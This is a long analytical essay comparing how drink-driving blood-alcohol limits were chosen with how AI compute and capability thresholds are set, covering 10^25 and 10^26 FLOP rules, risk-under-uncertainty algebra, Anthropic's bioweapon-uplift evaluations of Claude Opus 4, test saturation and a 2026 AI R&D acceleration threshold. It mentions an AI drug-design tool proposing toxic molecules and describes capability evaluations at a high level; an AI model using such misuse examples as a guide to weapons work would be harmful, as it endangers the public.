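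The American move to 0.10 also began before the Grand Rapids results. In 1958 a symposium at Indiana University concluded that a BAC of 0.05 impairs some drivers and a BAC of 0.10 impairs all. The National Safety Council's committee recommended 0.10 in 1960, and the model traffic code for states adopted it in 1962, two years before Borkenstein's team reported its results. The new evidence then helped persuade the states, which took years to change their laws. Much later they lowered their limits to 0.08, and Utah went further, to 0.05.

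Britain already had the risk curve when it chose its limit. The government proposed 80 milligrams (0.08) in a 1965 white paper, and ministers defended the figure with the Grand Rapids data. Parliament passed the limit in the Road Safety Act of 1967. Allsop had noted that 80 milligrams was the lowest level at which the Grand Rapids increase in risk was statistically significant, so there was a ready answer to anyone who called the limit arbitrary.

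But statistical significance is a poor way to choose a limit, because it depends on the size of the study as well as the danger at each level. If Borkenstein's team had found the same proportions in a quarter as many drivers, about 3,400 in all, the first band with a significant increase would have been 0.10 to 0.119. With four times as many drivers, it would have been 0.06 to 0.069.

The rest of the British law depended on politics. The government had wanted police to test drivers at random, but it dropped that plan after opposition and kept the 80-milligram limit.

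Sweden's limit of 0.02 is too low to have come from a crash curve. In the Grand Rapids data, the relative risk between 0.02 and 0.029 was 0.96. Sweden set its first limit at 0.08 in 1941, with a more serious offence at 0.15, then cut the lower figure to 0.05 in 1957 and to 0.02 in 1990. That is about as low as a limit can be while allowing for measurement error and traces of alcohol from food or medicine. Under the benefit-and-harm rule, it implies that driving after a drink is worth almost nothing. Swedish lawmakers were enforcing a norm that drivers should not drink at all, and laboratory evidence of impairment at low levels supported them.

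Canada's 1985 debate shows how people could read the same crash data and choose a higher limit. The justice department had asked whether to cut the limit from 80 to 50 milligrams. Donelson and Beirness, of the Traffic Injury Research Foundation, advised against the cut, noting that data "may be important but rarely suffice alone". They argued that a per se limit makes the reading irrefutable proof of an offence, so it should be set at a level where everybody's driving is impaired. Between 50 and 80 milligrams, only some people's driving was impaired, and police could already charge a visibly impaired driver in that range under a separate offence. The cut might also have doubled the number of drivers over the limit, when police already lacked the resources to deal with the existing ones.

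Their claim that frequent drinkers at 50 to 80 milligrams had no higher risk than the *average* non-drinking driver is misleading, because the daily drinkers in Grand Rapids were much safer than average when sober. A legislator who compares these drivers with other people will accept 0.08 more easily than one who compares them with themselves when sober. Their argument about police resources is stronger and does not depend on that comparison.

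### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

The American figure was published three months before it became policy. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, proposed regulating the most advanced models. An appendix considered how a law might define a model that could have dangerous abilities. One simple approach was to count every general-purpose model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP. The duties would then apply only to models more capable than those already known to lack dangerous abilities. The researchers did not derive the figure from an estimate of harm.

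On 30 October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order gave no reason for the number. According to KSL's 2024 news report *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, the people who wrote such rules called the number an imperfect starting point for separating the best existing systems from the next generation.

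At the time, 10^26 was about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. No known model exceeded that threshold, so the rule covered none when it began. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's first attempt at such a law, saw this as an advantage. He argued that companies had already tested existing models for highly hazardous abilities, so a threshold above all of them would spare models known to "lack the ability to cause critical harm".

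The order set a second, much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genes and proteins, so here the kind of harm did change the number. Specialised models need far less compute than language models, so a single threshold of 10^26 would miss them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-design tool. When researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it proposed tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

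The European Union started from the American figure. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) was a draft that the governments' negotiators circulated on 28 November 2023, in which a model above 10^26 FLOP was presumed to have high-impact capabilities. It also had a separate test of reach, which a model met once it had 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The American order had no test of reach, which is the AI counterpart of the number of drivers on the road.

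The final round of talks opened on 6 December, and two days later the negotiators agreed on 10^25. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the rules for these models as among the most contentious and heavily lobbied in the negotiations. The most likely reason for the tenfold cut is that the draft defined high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, but a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded every model then known.

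The officials' explanation fits this. TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reports that, at a briefing after the deal, a Commission official described 10^25 as a choice meant to capture the frontier models of the day. The official added that the negotiators had not considered whether it covered any particular model, and that companies would have to work out their own totals. The Commission later also said the number was meant to capture the most advanced models.

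GPT-4, the best-known model, was trained with roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. The European threshold of 10^25 was about half that, and the American threshold of 10^26 was about five times GPT-4's total. In March 2024 Jack Clark estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that reaching the European threshold on Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $10 million and reaching the American one about $104 million. He assumed that the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour, and he added 50% for failed runs. Many companies had spent $10 million on one training run, but few had spent $100 million.

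Observers disagreed about whether the European threshold was too high or too low. The day after the deal, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) called it too high, because as far as he knew only GPT-4, perhaps Gemini, and one or two other models exceeded it. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, predicted that Europe would regulate far more companies than it expected. Hacker was right about 2023, and Clark was right about later years. By April 2026, Bertuzzi was reporting that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold.

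### Three ways to choose an AI number

A regulator can base an AI threshold on the risk it will tolerate, on existing models, or on the number of models it can examine.

| Method | What the regulator needs to know | Number so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated risk | How the chance of serious harm rises with compute or ability | None |
| Reference model | The compute used for the best existing models | 10^25 in Europe, 10^26 in the United States |
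| Capacity to examine | The regulator's staffing and the number of models above each level | 10^26, recommended for Europe |

Choosing a limit by tolerated risk is the equivalent of the benefit-and-harm rule. Someone decides what chance of catastrophe is acceptable, testers find the level of capability at which a model poses that risk, and developers estimate how much compute produces that capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the risk, capability and compute thresholds separate functions, so none can replace another. Nobody followed these steps to set the compute limits of 10^25 or 10^26.

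Forecasts of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 show how hard the first step would be. Suppose such an outbreak would cost $1 trillion and a new model would bring $1 billion a year in benefits. At the median forecast of 0.3%, p × H is $3 billion, and the rule allows the model to raise the risk by a third. The middle half of the forecasts runs from 0.005% to 1%. At the upper end, the model may raise the risk by only 10%, while at the lower end it may multiply the risk by 21. Even if the forecasters agreed, no curve exists to convert the allowed increase in risk into FLOP.

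The calculation is easier for a trigger than for a cap. The investor Ben Horowitz objected to 10^26 by asking what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. That would be a serious objection to a cap, because B would be enormous. Under a trigger, the company may still build the model and has to pay only for testing and reporting. Suppose these duties cost $10 million per model and prevent one in ten of the catastrophes that models would otherwise cause. If a catastrophe does $1 trillion in damage, the duties are worth imposing on any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. If it does $1 billion in damage, the figure in New York's law, the chance has to exceed 10%. The evidence needed to justify a trigger therefore depends on the size of the disaster it is meant to prevent.

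A regulator can avoid these estimates by setting the threshold relative to a reference model. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (October 2023), a plan for making cloud companies identify their largest customers, proposed starting at the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. The regulator still has to decide whether to set the threshold below, at or above the level of the best existing models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares these options. A threshold above that level covers only models whose new abilities are hard to predict. With a threshold at that level, some of the models covered may already be dangerous. A threshold below it is the most cautious but may burden harmless models.

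Basing the threshold on a reference model also ties it to a date. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. If that pace held, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023 using only about 6 × 10^24. The threshold would have had to fall about 17-fold to keep covering models of that ability. If it were meant to cover only the leading models, it would have had to rise, because the largest training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year up to 2024.

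The right choice depends on the danger. If a model becomes dangerous once it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the number should fall as that ability costs less to develop, because the ability is no safer. The number should rise if the main worry is abilities nobody has seen before, because the leading models then matter most.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising Europe's threshold to 10^26, largely because of the regulator's capacity. They thought the regulator should examine the 10 to 20 most advanced models thoroughly, and that 10^25 would also catch older models that probably pose no systemic risk. A hypothetical office with 40 evaluators in teams of eight, with each team taking three months per model, could examine 20 models a year. It would rank the models it expects by compute and set the threshold just below the compute of the twentieth. That ranking is hard to forecast.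 Erben and colleagues' projections of how many models would pass 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

If the office's budget halved, its threshold would rise to just below the tenth model, although no model would have become safer. Donelson and Beirness made a similar argument about police resources in Canada, but they had crash data showing that the drivers they proposed to leave alone were at fairly low risk. AI regulators have no such data about the twenty-first model. The European rules reduce this problem because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable.

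The United States has since tried a fourth approach. An executive order of June 2026 directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and use it to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. The accompanying framework for companies is voluntary. Outsiders cannot examine a classified test, so they cannot challenge the threshold the way British and Canadian critics could challenge the 80-milligram alcohol limit.

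## Allowing for uncertainty in the curve

The benefit-and-harm rule needs a single relative risk at each level, but the evidence gives a range. At a BAC of 0.05, studies of crashes in general put the extra risk between 38% and 107%. Using the middle of the range would set the limit too high. The risk curve keeps getting steeper, so the extra harm if it is steeper than expected outweighs the harm avoided if it is flatter.

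### How doubt about the slope lowers the limit

Suppose a regulator wants to cap training compute. Let x be the number of powers of ten by which a model's compute exceeds that of a reference model, so x = 1 means ten times the compute and x = 2 a hundred times. In this invented case, the risk follows the same kind of curve that Zador and colleagues fitted to fatal crashes:

relative risk = e^(b × x)

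The slope b measures how fast risk rises. The regulator's best guess is b = 1, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the risk by about 2.7. The regulator tolerates a relative risk of 6, the same as for the $5 trip home.

As a simplified example, suppose b is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8, so its average is still 1. At x = 1.79, the relative risk is 6 if b is 1, 1.4 if b is 0.2, and 25 if b is 1.8. The average of the last two is about 13, more than twice what the regulator tolerates.

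A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, is a more realistic way to describe the doubt. Call its mean m and its standard deviation s, so that b has about a two-thirds chance of being within s of m. To find the expected risk, the regulator multiplies e^(bx) by the probability of each value of b and adds up the results. The exponent in that sum is

bx − (b − m)² ÷ 2s²

which rearranges to

mx + s²x² ÷ 2 − (b − m − s²x)² ÷ 2s²

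The last term belongs to another bell curve with the same width, centred on m + s²x. The area under it is 1, so it drops out, leaving

expected relative risk = e^(mx + s²x²/2)

The extra term, s²x²/2, is positive whenever there is any uncertainty and grows with the square of x. Uncertainty therefore matters most for models far beyond the reference model, where there is the least evidence.

With m = 1 and s = 0.8, a regulator who ignores the uncertainty solves e^x = 6 and gets x = 1.79, which sets the limit at about 62 times the reference compute. Allowing for the uncertainty changes the equation to x + 0.32x² = 1.79, which gives x = 1.27 and lowers the limit to about 19 times the reference compute.

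| Compute, relative to the reference | x | Risk at the average slope | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 19 times | 1.27 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 62 times | 1.79 | 6.0 | 17 |
| 100 times | 2 | 7.4 | 27 |
| 1,000 times | 3 | 20 | 358 |

The regulator thinks there is only an 8% chance that the slope is above 2.15, but slopes that steep account for half of the expected risk at 62 times the reference compute. The limit therefore depends heavily on how likely the regulator thinks these steep slopes are.

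The same correction hardly changes an alcohol limit. The Virginia Beach results imply a slope of about 17 per 1.0 of BAC, and a standard deviation of 4 is wide enough to make the lower figures from Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale plausible. For a tolerated relative risk of 4, the limit is 0.082 without the correction and 0.079 with it. Alcohol legislators could safely ignore this uncertainty because the crash studies had made it small, with s at about 24% of m, compared with 80% in the AI case.

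### Where the argument can fail

The result depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose instead that a dangerous ability appears suddenly, so that the relative risk stays at 1 and then jumps to 20 at some point between x = 0 and x = 4. The regulator's best guess is x = 2, but any point in the range is equally likely. Using the best guess alone, the limit is 100 times the reference compute for a tolerated risk of either 6 or 16. Accounting for the uncertainty lowers the limit to about 11 times for a tolerated risk of 6, but raises it to about 1,400 times for a tolerated risk of 16, because the jump may come later than expected. Uncertainty reliably lowers the limit only if the curve keeps getting steeper.

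The calculation also treats the benefits as known. If the regulator is unsure how valuable a larger model would be, and this uncertainty is independent of the slope, only the average benefit matters and the limit does not change. But benefits may also grow exponentially with compute, at an uncertain rate. By the same algebra, that uncertainty raises the expected benefit, so a lower limit needs another justification, possibly that people can still get a delayed benefit later but cannot reverse a catastrophe.

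The most serious problem is the tail of the distribution, where the slopes are very steep. Under the normal distribution, the chance that the slope b is 6 or more is about 2 in 10 billion. If the regulator thinks this is overconfident and adds a 1% chance that b is 6, the limit falls from 19 times the reference compute to about 8.5 times. With a 0.1% chance, it falls to about 15 times. These limits are quite different, but no foreseeable study could distinguish between the two probabilities that produce them.

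Student's t distribution, which statisticians use when they have few data, has even thicker tails. It makes the expected risk infinite for any x above zero, so the rule would forbid any model larger than the reference model, whatever its benefits. The economist Martin Weitzman raised a similar problem about climate change in 2009. One solution is to cap the relative risk, since a probability cannot exceed 100%. If the reference model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, no model can have a relative risk above 1,000. The expected risk is then finite, but the limit depends on a guess about the reference model's chance of causing a catastrophe.

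The calculation also assumes that the regulator cannot change the limit later. In the crude case where b is either 0.2 or 1.8, suppose a study will settle which is right within a year. The expected-risk rule allows about 21 times the reference compute today. If the study finds the steeper slope, the right limit is 10 times, and a model at 21 times has a relative risk of about 11. If it finds the flatter slope, no practical limit is needed. Holding the limit at 10 times for a year therefore means giving up a year's use of somewhat larger models to avoid an even chance of having allowed a model that is too dangerous. This is worthwhile if developers might release the model for anyone to download, since nobody can recall it afterwards. The case for waiting is weaker if the developer can switch the model off.

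Waiting helps only if it produces new evidence. Here it could, because models at ten times the reference compute would have a relative risk of 1.2 under one slope and 6 under the other. Researchers could detect that difference if the harm happened often enough to count. For a rare catastrophe, the regulator might learn almost nothing by waiting a year.

### Margins, confidence bounds and provisional numbers

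A regulator who distrusts the expected-risk formula has simpler options. One is to apply a safety margin by dividing the best-guess limit by a fixed factor. Toxicologists have traditionally taken the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divided it by 100 to get a safe dose for people. Another option is to use a lower confidence bound, the highest level at which the regulator can be, say, 95% sure that the risk is tolerable. The table applies each method to the AI case, first with the original uncertainty and then after research has halved it without changing the best guess.

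| Method | Limit with s = 0.8 | Limit with s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-guess slope, ignoring doubt | 62 times | 62 times |
| Expected risk | 19 times | 39 times |
| Safety margin of ten | 6 times | 6 times |
| 95% confidence bound | 6 times | 12 times |

A safety margin is easy to explain, but better research cannot raise the limit. The confidence bound and the expected-risk method both give developers a reason to pay for good studies. The confidence bound also avoids infinite expected risk, because it does not depend on how bad the worst 5% of cases could be. This is also its main fault, since a slope of 3 and a slope of 30 in that 5% count the same.

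With the confidence bound, greater uncertainty about the risk leads to a stricter limit on the developer. The reasoning behind Britain's 80-milligram limit, which ministers could defend on grounds of statistical significance, instead gives drivers the benefit of the doubt. Applied to AI, that reasoning would produce no limit at all, because the slope has about an 11% chance of being negative and so nobody has proved that more compute means more danger.

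The third option is a provisional number with a review date. A regulator can combine it with any of the methods above. It suits AI better than a permanent limit because s could shrink or grow a lot within a year. Its weakness is that the review can be delayed, so the regulator also has to specify whether the number stays in force or lapses if that happens.

### Why a test score is a lower bound on ability

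Companies face a similar choice when they decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. They compare a test score with a cutoff. The score is usually a lower bound on what the model can do, because a model may fail a task it is capable of if testers give it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too few attempts.

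A model's score can depend heavily on the scoring method. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, averaged 0.45 on a set of questions about creative biology, but scored 0.81 when the testers took its best answer from 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker would not know which of the 30 answers was correct. That is reasonable for this test, but the best attempt would be the better measure for tasks where an attacker could check the result, such as breaking into a computer.

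To get the most out of its models, Anthropic gave them tools, refined the instructions after studying their failures, and often tested versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Even so, on one virology test the finished models scored higher than those versions, which were supposed to show the models' full ability.

One exception is that a score can overstate ability if the answers have leaked. Anthropic found that on some computational biology tasks meant to test analysis, models did very well by looking up published results or recalling them from training.

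Weak tests mostly err in one direction, so their errors do not cancel out over many tests. The formula for an uncertain slope allows for errors in both directions, but a curve fitted to weak tests will also give a best guess that is too low. Adding more models to the data doesn't fix that.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic's own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the third of its AI Safety Levels, ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had used ASL-2 for all its earlier models.

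Anthropic used two kinds of test. A rule-out test is easy enough that a model that fails it is clearly below the threshold. A rule-in test is harder, and a model that passes it has probably crossed the threshold. Most of the tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually need trials with people.

In the main trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk.

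| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Opus 4 was below the 2.8 cutoff, and every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic nevertheless judged the result too close to rule out the dangerous ability. It didn't define the ± figures or give an interval for the uplift, but the arithmetic supports its caution under any likely meaning:

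| If ± 13% means | Approximate 95% interval for 2.53 |
|---|---|
| The standard deviation among nine participants | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| A 95% interval for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| One standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 |

All three intervals include 2.8, so a company that followed the confidence-bound method would have reached the same decision. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4, but the method would clear it only on the first reading, where its interval reaches 2.5, which is below the cutoff. On the second reading, the interval reaches 3.0.

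The upper cutoff had a different flaw. A cutoff set as a ratio needs a low baseline, but the internet-only group scored 25%, so an uplift of 5 times would have required the other group to score 125%. Anthropic's alternative cutoff, a gain of 0.8 (80 percentage points), would have required 105%. With this control group, the trial could have shown that a model was probably safe or given an unclear result, but it could not have shown that the model was dangerous.

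Other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would have ruled the ability out and one above 80% would have counted as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it did better than experts on 17, well below the cutoff of 27, though Anthropic considered the grading unreliable.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. It said in its announcement that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the higher standard. The policy required ASL-3 for any model that had reached a threshold or that Anthropic had not yet found to be sufficiently far below it. The limit was provisional because Anthropic could remove the safeguards if further tests showed they were unnecessary, but it had no review date.

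The precaution also had fairly minor drawbacks: it added a moderate amount of computation and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Wrongly leaving it out might have helped someone make a weapon. In that situation, a company doesn't need to be sure that a model is dangerous before protecting it.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked how well such tests reflect the danger of amateurs developing a weapon. Anthropic called written planning trials substantially weaker proxies for the real world, where an attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill, but it used a similar cutoff to be conservative. It translated trial results into real-world uplift with a probabilistic model, so the 2.8 cutoff is uncertain, as well as the 2.53 figure.

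Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The current version, in effect since July 2026, separates what the company plans to do itself from stricter steps it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the stricter steps that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### When tests run out of hard tasks

A rule-out test is useful only while models fail it. One of Anthropic's tests asked models to write a program that finds near-duplicate lines in a file, and a model passed the cutoff if at least 20% of its attempts succeeded. Opus 4 scored 33% and Sonnet 4 scored 28%, so Anthropic declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. The same happened to a virology test whose cutoff was the experts' average of 22.1%, because the previous generation of Claude had already passed it.

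Passing a saturated test removes the evidence that a model is safe, but it does not prove that the model is dangerous, because the test was easy on purpose. The statistical method behind the Epoch index shows how saturation affects the estimate of ability. Suppose a model attempts ten equally difficult tasks, the hardest the testers have.

| Tasks solved | Best estimate of ability, relative to the tasks | Rough 95% interval |
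|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | Equal to their difficulty | 1.2 units below to 1.2 above |
| 9 of 10 | 2.2 units above | 0.1 to 4.3 above |
| 10 of 10 | No upper limit | At least 0.8 above |

A model that scores ten out of ten could be slightly better than the tasks require or far better. As models approach the top of the test, s therefore grows, and so does the term s²x²/2. The expected-risk method then gives a lower limit just when companies want to build larger models.

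A company can instead compare a new model with its predecessor. Anthropic did this for the creative biology questions, which had no clear pass mark, and treated similar scores as weak evidence of safety. Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41. Anthropic recognised that if each model is only slightly better than the last, successive models can cross a threshold without any single improvement looking important.

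Another fallback is to ask the staff. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers agreed that Opus 4 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher, which supported the test results. Anthropic relied on a staff survey again in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed that report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

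### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic reached a different kind of threshold, one for the speed of AI development. The concern is that AI could accelerate research so much that safety work can't keep up. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways for Anthropic to meet the threshold. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have before. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to bring further acceleration.

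Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It calculated that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

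The August judgement was less cautious than the one on Opus 4. In 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards because a result 10% below the cutoff was too close to rule the ability out. In 2026, it did not count a figure 1.5% below the cutoff as meeting the threshold. This is partly because the rules were worded differently. The 2025 policy required stricter protection unless Anthropic could show that a model was well below the threshold. The 2026 threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects a doubling, so a figure just under 2 does not trigger it.

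METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the same question with later data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They compared the growth of its capability index since October 2025 with the growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

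| METR's estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval includes 2, and if we read it as a spread of plausible values, the chance that progress has at least doubled is close to even. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 reflects the analysts' choices, so a larger sample would not narrow it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An outsider with only public models would have found a slower trend.

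The reference period matters here as much as the reference group does for young drivers. If progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, the later speed-up looks larger than it is. METR listed this among the ways it could be wrong, and also noted that Anthropic's tests were increasingly saturated. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

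The quantity chosen for a threshold also matters. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output, because computing power also limits progress. She reasoned that software would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, which would require 4 to 9 times as much research labour. Allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find, she estimated that it would take about 10 times as much labour, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic would have crossed its threshold much earlier if it had defined it as a doubling of its researchers' output. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold as written.

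On 9 November, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

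A threshold based on expected progress avoids the delay of waiting to observe it. METR's comparison used about a year of scores, and a year at double speed contains two years of progress at the earlier rate. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators and that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened. Waiting for proof of a doubling would mean applying the safeguards after the research they were supposed to cover.

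The drawback is that outsiders can't check the judgement. Zinner points out that the filing neither names the future models behind the forecast nor gives the size and timing of the expected acceleration. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. If another company forecast that it would stay below a threshold, outsiders would be equally unable to dispute it. A company could reduce the problem by giving a regulator its forecast in advance, with an index score and a date. Officials could then compare the forecast with the actual score and learn how much to trust the next one.

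## Deciding what follows when the number is exceeded

In the late 1930s, a Norwegian driver with a BAC above 0.05 had committed an offence and normally went to prison, while in Indiana a BAC above 0.15 was only strong evidence for the prosecution. A legislature has to choose the consequence as well as the number, and a mistake in the number does more damage when the consequence is heavier.

### How alcohol law uses a reading

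The lightest option is to treat the reading as one piece of evidence. The prosecutor has to prove the driver was impaired, and the jury weighs the reading alongside the officer's description and the driver's account. The American scheme of the late 1930s treated readings between 0.05 and 0.15 this way. Such trials need an expert to explain what a BAC of 0.12 does to a driver, and two juries can reach opposite verdicts on the same reading.

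Under a presumption, the reading is enough to prove intoxication unless the defence rebuts it. This saves the expert's time in routine cases, but a driver can still call friends who thought he seemed sober. Such testimony helps heavy drinkers most, because tolerance helps them look sober. American presumptions became weaker in 1979, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Sandstrom v. Montana* that a judge may not tell jurors that they must presume an element of a crime unless the defendant disproves it. Judges could still tell jurors that they may infer intoxication from the reading.

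Under a per se limit, the prosecutor has to prove only that the person drove while over the limit, not that the person was impaired. Lawyers therefore argue about the testing machine, the sample and the timing of the test. A driver tested an hour after driving may claim that alcohol was still entering his blood and that he was under the limit at the wheel. Legislators have narrowed that argument. California presumes that a driver who tests at 0.08 or more within three hours of driving was also at 0.08 or more while driving. English law assumes that the level at the wheel was no lower than the level in the sample, unless the driver proves that he drank after driving.

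American states moved from presumptions to per se limits mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, and Congress began offering them grants to do so in 1982. To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose that 90 of 100 drivers at 0.10 are impaired, and that juries using a presumption convict 70% of the impaired drivers and 20% of the others. The juries convict 65 people, two of them unimpaired, and acquit 27 impaired drivers. A per se limit convicts all 100, including the ten who were unimpaired.

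The risk curve let legislators defend those ten convictions. They now had to claim only that people who drive at 0.10 crash far more often than sober drivers, not that each driver at 0.10 was drunk. Drivers objected that they could not know their own BAC, but California's Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983), reasoning that anyone who has drunk a substantial amount has fair warning.

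Many countries attach different consequences to different readings. Germany has one of the more elaborate systems.

| BAC | Driver | Consequence in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Any alcohol | Under 21, or in the first two years of a licence | Fine and a penalty point |
| 0.03 | Anyone who also drives badly or crashes | Criminal offence |
| 0.05 | Anyone | Fine of €500 or more and a driving ban of at least a month |
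| 0.11 | Anyone | Criminal offence, with no need to show bad driving |
| 0.16 | Anyone | Medical and psychological examination before driving again |

Germany's Federal Court of Justice set the 0.11 level in 1990 by holding that every driver is unfit at 0.10 and adding 0.01 for measurement error. Donelson and Beirness had argued in Canada that a test result should be irrefutable proof of a crime only at levels where everybody is impaired, and the German court applied the same principle. At 0.05, where some drivers are still fairly safe, the penalty is administrative. A driver whose true level is 0.049 but who tests at 0.051 wrongly pays €500 and loses a month of driving, but does not get a criminal record.

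Tiers can also depend on who is driving. US federal rules set a limit of 0.04 for commercial drivers, whose vehicles can do more damage, and every state sets a limit of 0.02 or lower for drivers under 21, who crash more often even when sober. But each added tier creates another boundary to argue over.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars call a fixed number a rule and a general requirement, such as "drive safely", a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and law professor Louis Kaplow argued that the main difference is when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers set a speed limit of 55 miles an hour before anyone drives. If the law bans "excessive speed" instead, a court decides afterwards how fast was too fast, and drivers have to guess what it will decide.

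A rule therefore costs more to write than a standard but less to apply. If writing the rule costs F and it saves s in each case, the rule is cheaper once there are more than F ÷ s cases. Suppose research and debate on an alcohol limit cost $50 million and the limit saves $2,000 a case. The limit pays for itself after 25,000 cases, far fewer than the several hundred thousand drivers American police arrest for drink-driving each year.

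For AI, by contrast, if a threshold also cost $50 million and saved $500,000 per model, it would take 100 models to pay for itself. A regulator that examines 20 models a year would need five years to reach that total, and the threshold would be out of date well before then. On cost alone, judging each model individually makes more sense.

Kaplow's other consideration favours a number, because people can obey a rule more easily when they can find out what it requires before they act. A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run wants to know in advance which duties it will have. It can calculate how much compute it will use, but not whether an official will later find its model unreasonably risky. The AI laws combine the two approaches, using a number to decide which companies have duties and mostly general language to describe those duties.

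### What the AI numbers trigger

The European threshold works as a presumption. A company has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model passes 10^25 FLOP, or once the company knows that it will. The company can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, based on factors such as test results and the number of business users. Staying below the threshold therefore doesn't protect a company the way a reading below 0.05 protected a driver under Indiana's scheme.

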